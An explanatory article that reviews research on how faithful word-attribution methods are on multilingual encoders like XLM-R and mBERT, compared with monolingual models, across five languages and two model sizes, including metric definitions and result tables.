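# Do explanation methods transfer across languages and model sizes? Evidence from XLM-R and other multilingual encoders

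## Multilingual encoders, attribution methods and how explanations are scored

A multilingual encoder is a neural network that turns text in many languages into vectors (lists of numbers), which a small classifier can use to predict a label. An attribution method scores each input word by how much it contributed to one such prediction. If a model labels a Spanish restaurant review as negative, the scores should pick out the words that led to that label. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on English-only models, as Zhao and Aletras note in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024). That evidence alone gives a bank or court that runs one model over twenty languages little reason to trust the scores in the nineteen that aren't English.

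### XLM-R and its relatives

Most current language models are transformers, which split a text into pieces called tokens, give each token a vector and update the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, a token's new vector mixes in information from other tokens, in proportions set by attention weights. An encoder updates each token using the text on both sides of it. A decoder, the design behind chatbots, uses only the text before the token, because it generates text from left to right. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes encoders as strong at text comprehension and decoders as strong at free generation. The best-known encoder is Google's BERT. RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, and mBERT is a version trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

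XLM-R applies RoBERTa's training method to 100 languages. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained it on 2.5 terabytes of filtered web pages by hiding some of the tokens in each passage and having the network predict them from the rest. They gave it no translations or language labels, so any correspondence it learned between "dog" and "perro" comes from processing all the languages with the same weights.

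The amount of text per language was very unequal, with 301 GiB for English and 1.6 GiB for Swahili. To keep English from dominating, the researchers sampled each language in proportion to its share of the data raised to the power 0.3. This reduced the ratio of English to Swahili tokens from about 200 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

XLM-R's tokenizer splits text into subwords from a fixed list of 250,002 entries shared by all 100 languages. *XLM-V* (2023) reports that the list came from applying the unigram language model, a statistical procedure, to a billion lines sampled from the training text. Frequent words stay whole, and rare ones are split into several pieces. The average number of pieces per word, called fertility, varies with the language and the tokenizer.

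Conneau and colleagues approximate the number of parameters in an encoder as $4LH^2 + 2LHF + VH$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the length of the vectors, $F$ the width of the inner layers and $V$ the number of subwords. For XLM-R base ($L=12$, $H=768$, $F=3072$), the first two terms come to about 85 million. The last term, a table with one vector for each subword, adds 192 million. English RoBERTa base has the same first two terms but only 50,000 subwords, so its table has about 38 million parameters. XLM-R base is therefore more than twice the size of RoBERTa base, almost entirely because of its larger vocabulary.

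A developer adapts an encoder to a task by fine-tuning it, which means adding a small classification layer on top and training the whole network a little further on labelled examples. With a multilingual encoder, the examples can all be in English, and the model can then be run on Thai or Urdu without further training. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. The standard test is XNLI, a set of sentence pairs in 15 languages. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling* (Goyal, Du and colleagues, 2021) added two much larger versions of XLM-R, called XL and XXL. The accuracies below, in percent, are for models fine-tuned on English only.

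| Model | Layers | Vector length | Parameters | English | Swahili | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 12 | 768 | 172M | 82.1 | 50.4 | 66.3 |
| XLM-R base | 12 | 768 | 270M | 85.8 | 66.5 | 76.2 |
| XLM-R large | 24 | 1,024 | 550M | 89.1 | 73.9 | 80.9 |
| XLM-R XL | 36 | 2,560 | 3.5B | 90.7 | 75.3 | 82.3 |
| XLM-R XXL | 48 | 4,096 | 10.7B | 91.6 | 76.2 | 83.1 |

Conneau and colleagues chose their final models using validation data from all 15 languages, which they concede is not fully zero-shot. The large model processed about 6 trillion tokens in training, while XL and XXL processed half a trillion each, so the last two rows of the table differ from the third in amount of training as well as model size.

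By 2026 XLM-R is no longer the best encoder of its size, but it is still widely used. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) wrote in *mmBERT* that it had remained the state of the art for six years. Their 307-million-parameter model, trained on text from over 1,800 languages, averages 72.8 on the multi-task benchmark XTREME, against 70.4 for XLM-R base. Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *MrBERT* under a different protocol and got 77.8 for mmBERT and 75.4 for XLM-R base. In both studies XLM-R base was slightly better at part-of-speech tagging. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) report in *EuroBERT* that the 2.1-billion-parameter version of their model, which covers only 15 languages, scores slightly higher than XLM-R XL on XNLI (84.1 to 83.7) but lower on recognising names (95.2 to 96.3). Some newer models are also built on XLM-R. BGE-M3 and multilingual-E5-large,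 the two strongest encoders in *UOL@IDEM at BEA 2026 Shared Task 1* (2026), are based on XLM-R large, and the fine-tuned encoders in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (November 2026) still use XLM-R base.

### How attribution methods assign scores

Below, the input has $n$ tokens, $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ (the vector that enters the first layer), and $f$ is the model's score for its predicted class.

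The cheapest method reads off the attention weights. Encoders place a marker at the start of the input, and the classifier works from the marker's final vector. The weight that the marker gives to token $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}$$

where $q$ is a vector computed from the marker, $k_i$ one computed from token $i$, and $m$ their length. Zhao and Aletras take these weights from the last layer. They also test scaled attention, which multiplies each weight by its gradient, the rate at which $f$ changes with that weight. The trouble with attention, as DeYoung, Jain and colleagues explain in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of English text classifiers, is that an encoder has already entangled the inputs. By the last layer the vector at position $i$ carries information from the whole sentence, so a high weight there need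 not mean that word $i$ mattered.

Input-times-gradient goes back to the embeddings themselves. For dimension $k$ of token $i$ the score is

$$u_{ik} = e_{ik} \times \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

This estimates how much $f$ would fall if that number were set to zero, assuming that $f$ is a straight line in between, which it often isn't. For example, if a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards, its gradient at an input of 2 is zero. The score is therefore also zero, even though setting the input to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

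Integrated gradients repairs this by adding up gradients along the way. The method, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, needs a baseline input $e'$, for text usually a vector of zeros at every position, and follows the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$u_{ik} = (e_{ik} - e'_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(e' + t(e - e'))}{\partial e_{ik}}\, dt$$

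For the flat function above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the change in the function's output. In general the scores sum to $f(e) - f(e')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Several sets of axioms single out this formula, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The user still has to choose the baseline, and one option, a sequence of zero vectors, does not correspond to a sentence in any language.

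Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output and hands the score $f$ back through the network. If neuron $j$ in one layer has relevance $R_j$, each neuron $i$ in the layer below receives a share in proportion to what it fed into $j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to $j$. Repeating the step down to the embeddings gives each token its relevance. Attention and normalisation layers need their own rules, and different rules yield different scores. DeepLIFT, a related method, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), neither method satisfies implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the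 same attributions. This is a drawback when comparing networks.

LIME treats the model as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain one prediction by fitting a simple model in its neighbourhood. For a text the steps are:

1. Make many copies of the sentence, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record $f$.
3. Give more weight to the copies that stay closer to the original.
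4. Fit a linear model, with few non-zero coefficients, that predicts $f$ from which words are present.
5. Take each word's coefficient as its score.

Because the copies are random, two runs can produce different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this and other sources of uncertainty in the fitted scores.

SHAP takes its scores from Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. With $N$ the set of words and $f(S)$ the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present, word $i$ receives

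$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The SHAP score of word $i$ is the average change in the model's output when that word is added, taken over every order in which the words could be added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives "not good" a probability of 0.1 of being positive, "good" alone 0.9, "not" alone 0.3 and an empty text 0.5. Then "not" scores $\frac{1}{2}[(0.3-0.5)+(0.1-0.9)] = -0.5$ and "good" scores $\frac{1}{2}[(0.9-0.5)+(0.1-0.3)] = 0.1$. The two scores add up to $-0.4$, which is exactly the change from 0.5 to 0.1. Palikhe and colleagues note that LIME does not guarantee this. Exact SHAP scores require the output for every subset of words, and 20 words have over a million subsets, so in practice SHAP works from a sample. Palikhe and colleagues add that there is no agreed replacement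 for a word that the method removes.

### From subwords to words

People judge explanations by the word, while gradient methods return one number for every dimension of every subword. Two rounds of aggregation lie in between. For the first, Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods in Natural Language Inference*, compare the mean over the $d$ dimensions with the L2 norm:

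$$\omega_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} u_{ik} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \omega_i = \sqrt{\sum_{k} u_{ik}^2}$$

The mean keeps the sign, so a word can count against the prediction, but positive and negative values cancel across dimensions. The L2 norm prevents this cancelling but loses the sign.

The second round combines the scores of a word's subwords, using the same options or a plain sum. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into three pieces with the invented scores 0.30, −0.10 and 0.20. The sum is 0.40, the mean 0.13 and the L2 norm 0.37. If the unsplit word "film" has a score of 0.25, "unbelievable" ranks above it by sum or norm but below it by mean. The sum preserves completeness, but it also gives a word with many pieces more chances to accumulate score, which matters when two languages or tokenizers split words at different rates. LIME and SHAP avoid the second round when they delete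 whole words.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be one without the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. Its example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it.

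Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations help users make better decisions doesn't measure it either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how it works. And since every explanation simplifies, it is always possible to find a counterexample to any method. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose assessing how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

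Plausibility is easier to measure. Annotators mark the words that justify a label, known as the human rationale. If a method picks out a definite set of words, token F1 combines precision (the share of its words that annotators also marked) and recall (the share of the annotators' words that it found). A looser variant counts a highlighted span as correct when its overlap with a human span, divided by their union, exceeds 0.5. For methods that only rank words, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the words annotators marked are near the top of the ranking. Annotators themselves disagree somewhat about which words to mark. On film reviews, individual annotators agreed with the majority at a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

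DeYoung and colleagues used both attention and LIME to explain one BERT-based classifier on the same film reviews. Attention agreed better with the human rationales (an area under the curve of 0.417, against 0.280 for LIME), but LIME did better on comprehensiveness, a test of faithfulness (0.187, against 0.129 for attention).

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a worked example

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both work by erasure. Let $p(x)$ be the probability the model gives to its predicted class on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale, the top-scoring words according to some attribution method. DeYoung and colleagues define

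$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the rationale. If the rationale really drove the prediction, removing it should hurt, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only the rationale should hardly matter, so in this version low sufficiency is good.

Both depend on how many words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeat the measurement for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average. With $B$ the set of lengths and $r_k$ the rationale at the $k$-th length,

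$$\frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|B|} \big[p(x) - p(x \setminus r_k)\big]$$

and likewise for sufficiency. The sum starts at $k=0$, an empty rationale, which is why the divisor is one more than the number of lengths.

In an invented example, a model labels the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful" positive with probability 0.90. An attribution method ranks "wonderful" first, then "truly", "acting", "but" and the second "is". The sentence has ten words, so explanations that are 10, 20 and 50% of its length contain one, two and five words.

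| Words in rationale | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.93 | −0.03 |

Over the three non-empty rationale lengths, comprehensiveness averages 0.48 and sufficiency 0.03. When the empty rationale is included, as the formula requires, the averages are 0.36 and 0.125. The explanation is the same in both cases, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers averaged them the same way. The last sufficiency value is negative because the model is more confident without "the plot is thin".

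Zhao and Aletras reverse sufficiency to $1 - \max(0, p(x) - p(r))$, so that higher scores are better. They then rescale it to give 0 for an empty input and 1 for a rationale that fully preserves the prediction. For the single word "wonderful", the raw value is 0.92 and the empty input's is 0.60, so the rescaled sufficiency is $(0.92 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60) = 0.80$. Dividing comprehensiveness by the same 0.40 gives 0.75. Finally, they divide each score by the score of a random word ranking, so a result above 1 is better than chance. For most tasks, they use rationale lengths of 10, 20 and 50%.

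### The objection to deleting words

Erasure tests can produce unnatural sentences, such as "The plot is thin but the acting is truly". When the model's probability drops from 0.90 to 0.60 on this input, the cause may be the missing evidence, or it may be that the input is unlike anything in the model's training data. Zaman and Belinkov, following earlier work by Bastings and Filippova, regard this ambiguity as the main drawback of erasure tests. It also affects LIME and SHAP, since both base their scores on the model's response to sentences with words removed. LIME's strong comprehensiveness in the ERASER results may be partly due to this similarity, because the method and the test measure nearly the same thing.

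A random ranking is a partial control. On the ERASER film reviews, deleting randomly ranked words gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058, far below LIME's 0.187, so deletion alone does not account for most of LIME's score. But losing its one telling adjective may still damage a sentence more than losing random words does. One alternative is to retrain the model on texts with the words removed, which makes those texts familiar but tests a new model instead of the original. Zhao and Aletras add "soft" versions of both measures, which perturb every token according to its score instead of deleting any outright. Zaman and Belinkov use translations instead of deletion. A sentence and its translation are both natural inputs, and a faithful method should give matching words similar scores, though this test works only on a multilingual model.

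### Three things "transfer" can mean

The first kind of transfer is between languages, with the model held fixed. For example, a developer might fine-tune XLM-R on English and ask whether integrated gradients is as trustworthy on its Bulgarian predictions as on its English ones. This is the situation in Zaman and Belinkov's translation test. However, XLM-R base gets 85.8% of XNLI right in English and only 66.5% in Swahili, so poor explanations in Swahili could be due to the model's lower accuracy rather than the explanation method.

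Someone who needs to classify only Spanish reviews can use XLM-R or an encoder trained on Spanish alone. Zhao and Aletras compare the two kinds of model for the same language by subtracting the monolingual model's faithfulness score from the multilingual model's. This difference is the faithfulness gap. Single-language models are often more accurate. *moBERTo* (2026) cites Portuguese, French and Vietnamese encoders that beat mBERT and XLM-R on benchmarks in their own languages. In *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026), the best Latvian encoder led on nearly every task, though XLM-R large beat it on one. If explanations were also better on single-language models, there would be little reason to use XLM-R where a good alternative exists. But the gap compares scores from two different networks, and researchers disagree about whether such scores share a scale.

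Transfer can also be from a small model to a large one. XLM-R base and large allow a fairly clean comparison of size because they share a vocabulary and training text. Size is much harder to isolate when comparing a multilingual model with a monolingual one. Zhao and Aletras list XLM-R base at 278 million parameters and the French RoBERTa they pair it with at 124 million, but the two also differ in training text, tokenizer and number of languages. Nearly all of XLM-R's extra parameters are in its subword embedding table, and a sentence uses only a few rows of that table, so the two models do about the same amount of computation per token.

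## XLM-R and mBERT against single-language models in five languages

Zhao and Aletras (2024) compared attribution methods on multilingual and single-language encoders in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate. Explanations were mostly less faithful on XLM-R than on single-language RoBERTa models, but mostly more faithful on mBERT than on single-language BERT models.

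### Models, tasks and scores

For each of the five languages, Zhao and Aletras compared a monolingual BERT with mBERT and a monolingual RoBERTa with XLM-R base, using ten monolingual models in all. They used publicly available models because a practitioner would choose among those, so the models in a pair differ in more than the number of languages. For example, the French BERT was trained on 11 billion tokens of the Europeana collection and distinguishes capital letters, while their version of mBERT was trained on 3.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and ignores capitals. The training data for the monolingual RoBERTa models ranges from 0.4 billion tokens for Chinese to 135 billion for Spanish, compared with 167 billion for XLM-R.

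Each language has three tasks, 15 in all. Spanish and French have the same three: judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews, recognising paraphrases (PAWS-X) and inference (XNLI). English and Chinese share no dataset with any other language. The researchers fine-tuned every model on training data in the test language, so the experiment doesn't test zero-shot transfer. They trained each model three times per task and explained only the best of the three, so the results don't show how much faithfulness varies between training runs.

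They then applied five methods to each model: attention, scaled attention, input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Four models, three tasks and five methods give 60 combinations per language. The paper counts 480 evaluation cases per language and 2,400 in total. That would fit if each combination has eight scores: sufficiency and comprehensiveness at three rationale lengths each, plus the two soft measures described below.

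In all their scores, higher is better and a random word ranking scores 1. For example, if a rationale has a rescaled sufficiency of 0.80 and the same number of random words gets 0.50, the final score is 1.60. For the two tasks with texts of over 200 tokens, the rationale lengths are 1, 5 and 10% instead of 10, 20 and 50%.

### Results by language

The table gives accuracy averaged over three tasks and the faithfulness gap (multilingual minus monolingual) averaged over tasks and methods. A negative gap means explanations were less faithful on the multilingual model.

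| Language | Pair | Accuracy, monolingual | Accuracy, multilingual | Sufficiency gap | Comprehensiveness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | RoBERTa, XLM-R | 0.852 | 0.841 | −0.143 | −0.378 |
| Chinese | RoBERTa, XLM-R | 0.816 | 0.825 | −0.005 | −0.157 |
| Spanish | RoBERTa, XLM-R | 0.857 | 0.849 | −0.153 | −0.121 |
| French | RoBERTa, XLM-R | 0.822 | 0.851 | −0.193 | −0.455 |
| Hindi | RoBERTa, XLM-R | 0.693 | 0.718 | −0.009 | −0.018 |
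| English | BERT, mBERT | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| Chinese | BERT, mBERT | 0.833 | 0.819 | 0.036 | 0.129 |
| Spanish | BERT, mBERT | 0.849 | 0.852 | 0.123 | 0.168 |
| French | BERT, mBERT | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.083 | 0.202 |
| Hindi | BERT, mBERT | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.039 | −0.080 |

Average accuracy never differs by more than 3.1 percentage points. The faithfulness gap is largest in French, where comprehensiveness is 1.510 for French RoBERTa and 1.055 for XLM-R. XLM-R is the more accurate of the two, so a developer who chose between them by accuracy alone would get less faithful explanations.

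All ten averages for XLM-R are negative, but three of them (sufficiency in Chinese and both measures in Hindi) are within 0.02 of zero. All ten for mBERT are positive except comprehensiveness in Hindi. (The summary table implies a gap of −0.020 there, but the paper's results by method average −0.080.) The pattern is less uniform for individual methods. Out of 50 combinations of language, method and measure, 42 are lower on XLM-R than on RoBERTa, and 40 are higher on mBERT than on BERT.

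Across the five languages, XLM-R's gap averages −0.100 in sufficiency and −0.226 in comprehensiveness, while mBERT's averages 0.072 and 0.100. Zhao and Aletras report p-values of 0.006 for XLM-R's sufficiency gap and 0.005 and 0.007 for mBERT's two gaps. These p-values probably overstate the certainty because the individual gaps are far from independent. The five methods all explain the same fine-tuned models on the same texts, and attention and scaled attention give nearly identical scores.

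The gap between multilingual and single-language models has opposite signs for XLM-R and mBERT, so training on many languages cannot alone explain it. Zhao and Aletras attribute the difference to model size and to how the tokenizers split words.

### Results by task

The averages by language hide large differences between tasks. The next table averages the paper's comprehensiveness scores over the five methods for each task.

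| Language | Task | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Film-review sentiment (SST) | 1.45 | 0.97 |
| English | News topics (AG News) | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| English | Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 1.51 | 0.98 |
| Chinese | Review sentiment (ChnSentiCorp) | 1.46 | 1.05 |
| Chinese | Keyword recognition (KR) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Chinese | Short text pairs (Ant) | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Spanish | Review sentiment | 1.39 | 1.02 |
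| Spanish | Inference (XNLI) | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Spanish | Paraphrase (PAWS-X) | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| French | Review sentiment | 2.07 | 1.03 |
| French | Inference (XNLI) | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| French | Paraphrase (PAWS-X) | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Hindi | Inference (BBC) | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Hindi | News topics (BBC) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Hindi | Inference (XNLI) | 1.31 | 1.06 |

Comprehensiveness averages 0.58 lower on XLM-R than on RoBERTa for the four sentiment tasks, but only 0.10 lower for the other eleven, and about half of that smaller gap comes from MultiRC. Review sentiment alone accounts for roughly three quarters of the French gap. The Hindi gap may be small mainly because Hindi is the only language in the study without a sentiment task, rather than because of the language itself.

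XLM-R's scores are a bigger concern than the gap. Without AG News, its comprehensiveness averages 1.04 over the remaining 14 tasks, compared with 1.27 for the RoBERTa models. By this measure, removing an attribution method's top-ranked words usually affects XLM-R's prediction barely more than removing random words does.

For mBERT too, most of the gap comes from a few tasks. On review sentiment, comprehensiveness is higher on mBERT than on the single-language model in both Spanish (1.64 against 1.13) and French (1.77 against 1.14). On inference and paraphrase in those two languages, all four models score within 0.03 of 1, so there is hardly any faithfulness to compare. On English film reviews, BERT scores higher than mBERT (1.43 against 1.27). The negative average for Hindi comes almost entirely from news topics (1.55 on BERT, 1.32 on mBERT).

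Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on encoders in 2025 or 2026. The closest later study, *ICE* (2026), tests generative models in several languages. It raises the same concern that if each language has its own texts, the effect of the language cannot be separated from that of the texts. After a control with translated texts, *ICE* reports that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, language, dataset and way of altering the input, and it does not rank the languages.

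### Results by attribution method

Zhao and Aletras find the largest gaps for integrated gradients. This is clearly true on mBERT, but only partly true on XLM-R.

| Method | XLM-R, sufficiency | XLM-R, comprehensiveness | mBERT, sufficiency | mBERT, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −0.070 | −0.261 | 0.082 | 0.133 |
| Scaled attention | −0.086 | −0.239 | 0.079 | 0.130 |
| Input-times-gradient | −0.121 | −0.162 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
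| Integrated gradients | −0.113 | −0.265 | 0.176 | 0.154 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.111 | −0.201 | 0.020 | 0.070 |

On XLM-R, input-times-gradient has a slightly larger sufficiency gap than integrated gradients, and attention has almost the same comprehensiveness gap as integrated gradients. However, Zhao and Aletras find significant differences in both model families only for integrated gradients.

Integrated gradients has the highest comprehensiveness of the five methods on XLM-R, so its large gap does not make it a poor choice there. It scores 1.13, down from 1.39 on the RoBERTa models, while attention scores 1.12, input-times-gradient 1.03 and DeepLIFT 1.01. The two weakest methods have smaller comprehensiveness gaps partly because they were closer to chance on the single-language models.

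### Rationale length

For mBERT and BERT, Zhao and Aletras give the sufficiency gap separately for two rationale lengths.

| Language | Gap at 10% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.128 | −0.042 |
| Chinese | 0.093 | 0.055 |
| Spanish | 0.236 | 0.027 |
| French | 0.129 | 0.036 |
| Hindi | −0.055 | 0.075 |
| Average | 0.106 | 0.030 |

The Spanish gap shrinks by almost 90%, and the English and Hindi gaps change sign. The paper's text describes the Spanish figures as a comparison of XLM-R with RoBERTa, but they come from the table for mBERT and BERT. The average gap is significant at 10% (p = 0.008) but not at 50% (p = 0.082).

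The likely reason is that half of a text is usually enough for any ranking. In a 20-word review, a random 10% rationale has two words and will probably miss the ones that matter. A random 50% rationale has ten and will often include some of them. Both models' scores then move towards 1, and the gap closes.

An earlier study of English models, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023), tested the standard "hard" measures, which delete whole words, on film reviews and news articles. As rationales grew longer, the measures became better at distinguishing real explanations from random ones up to a point, then became worse. Short rationales therefore give a sharper comparison between models. They also produce the least natural inputs, since a sufficiency test at 10% may leave the model only two isolated words to classify.

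### Soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness

The 2023 paper proposes soft versions of both measures, which need no rationale length. They blank out part of every token's embedding, with the share depending on the token's score. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ and $s_i$ its attribution score on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered embedding is

$$e_i' = e_i \odot z_i, \qquad z_{ik} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

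Here $z_i$ is a random string of ones and zeros as long as the embedding, $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry, and $q_i$ is the chance that an entry is kept. Soft sufficiency uses $q_i = s_i$, so important tokens stay mostly intact, while soft comprehensiveness uses $q_i = 1 - s_i$, so they lose the most entries. The rest of the calculation, including the rescaling, is the same as for the hard measures, but uses the altered text instead of the shortened one.

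In a base-size encoder, an embedding has 768 entries. For a token with a score of 0.9, soft sufficiency keeps about 691 of them and soft comprehensiveness about 77. For a token with a score of 0.2, they keep about 154 and 614.

Soft measures are meant to keep inputs closer to the model's training data, because they remove a token completely only if its score is extreme. They are also meant to use the scores themselves. Hard measures rate two methods equally if both choose the same top words, even when one method gives nearly all the weight to a single word.

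Zhao and Aletras tested the measures by their diagnosticity, which is how often a measure rates a real method's explanation above a random one for the same text. Averaged over four English tasks and five methods, soft comprehensiveness scored 52.9%, against 39.4% for the hard version, and soft sufficiency scored 46.2%, against 34.9%. The soft measures are better, but random guessing would score 50%. Ties count as failures, which may partly explain the low scores. Results also vary greatly by task, with soft sufficiency scoring 56.0% on biomedical abstracts but only 29.4% on AG News.

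### Why the gap nearly vanishes under the soft measures

In the five-language comparison, the multilingual and single-language models score almost the same on the soft measures. The average difference for XLM-R is 0.015 in soft sufficiency and −0.011 in soft comprehensiveness, and for mBERT the averages are −0.001 and 0.002. The largest average difference for any language is 0.051, in soft sufficiency between Chinese RoBERTa and XLM-R. Zhao and Aletras describe the soft differences as not significant, although their table gives a p-value of 0.018 for XLM-R's small deficit in soft comprehensiveness.

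They suggest that fixed rationale lengths bias the hard measures, and that scoring the whole input is less sensitive to how a tokenizer splits words. On this reading, XLM-R's overall distribution of scores is as faithful as RoBERTa's, and only the top of its ranking is less faithful.

Alternatively, the soft measures may be too insensitive to detect a gap. All 60 soft comprehensiveness scores for English, covering three tasks, four models and five methods, lie between 1.17 and 1.22, while the hard scores for the same combinations range from 0.92 to 3.21. Average soft comprehensiveness is close to 1.10 for all four models in French and close to 1.00 for all four in Chinese and Hindi. A measure that gives nearly the same result for every method and task in a language is unlikely to distinguish two models.

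Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identify a further problem. The expected share of the input that soft sufficiency keeps equals the average attribution score:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

A method that assigns higher scores therefore keeps more of the text and can look more faithful for that reason alone. Huang and Chan tested this on film reviews with Llama 3.1, a generative model, using a variant that blanks out whole embeddings. Random scores got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, beating two established methods, integrated gradients (0.089) and DeepLIFT (0.087). Random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18 and DeepLIFT kept 20.

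They fix this by raising all the scores to a common power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text. For instance, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half the input on average. Raising each to the power 2.75 reduces that to 30% without changing the order of the scores. With this correction, most methods beat random scores, but mainly when the test keeps more than half of the words.

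The formula for the share kept also applies to encoders, although Huang and Chan did not test them. If integrated gradients gives flatter scores on XLM-R than on RoBERTa, the soft measures remove different amounts of information from the two models. Dividing by a random baseline does not correct for this, because the random scores have their own average. The near-zero soft gap is therefore weak evidence that explanations are equally faithful on both models. The hard gap remains the clearer finding, even though it depends on task and length.

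### Function words in multilingual rationales

Zhao and Aletras also read rationales from both kinds of model and found that those from multilingual models more often contained pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and articles, while those from monolingual models contained more nouns and adjectives. The paper gives no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown. The researchers suspect that monolingual models are more specialised in the vocabulary of their language.

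Word splitting may also contribute. Spanish BERT keeps "desagradable" ("unpleasant") whole, while mBERT splits it into three pieces. If the word's score is spread over the pieces, an unsplit "de" or "la" can rank above each of them.

A rationale full of function words may be faithful even if it looks unconvincing. Because an encoder mixes information between tokens, the vector for a preposition may carry some of the meaning of the noun beside it. Zhao and Aletras (2023) suggested this mixing as the reason DeepLIFT selected "from" and "in" alongside the drug name "aliskiren" in a medical abstract. The results for mBERT also suggest that such rationales can be faithful. Its explanations scored higher on faithfulness than those of single-language BERT models in most comparisons, even though the researchers noticed more function words in multilingual rationales generally.

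## Model size and word splitting as causes of the difference

Zhao and Aletras suggest two reasons why explanations were less faithful on XLM-R than on single-language RoBERTa models: XLM-R is larger, and it splits words into more pieces. Larger models got lower sufficiency scores in their tests, but XLM-R base is larger than RoBERTa base only in its vocabulary, so size is a poor explanation of the difference between them. There is better evidence for word splitting, from an experiment that gave XLM-R a French tokenizer, although that experiment also changed other things.

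### Larger versions of XLM-R and BERT

XLM-R base has at least 2.2 times as many parameters as each single-language RoBERTa, while mBERT has about 1.5 times as many as most single-language BERTs. If size caused the gap, an even larger XLM-R should do worse. To test this, Zhao and Aletras repeated the comparison with XLM-R large, which has 550 million parameters and the same tokenizer and training text as the base version. They used the same RoBERTa models, so any change in the gap comes from XLM-R.

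| Language | Sufficiency gap, base | Sufficiency gap, large | Comprehensiveness gap, base | Comprehensiveness gap, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.143 | −0.300 | −0.378 | −0.250 |
| Chinese | −0.005 | −0.116 | −0.157 | −0.183 |
| Spanish | −0.153 | −0.240 | −0.121 | −0.099 |
| French | −0.193 | −0.236 | −0.455 | −0.434 |
| Hindi | −0.009 | −0.035 | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| Average | −0.100 | −0.186 | −0.226 | −0.197 |

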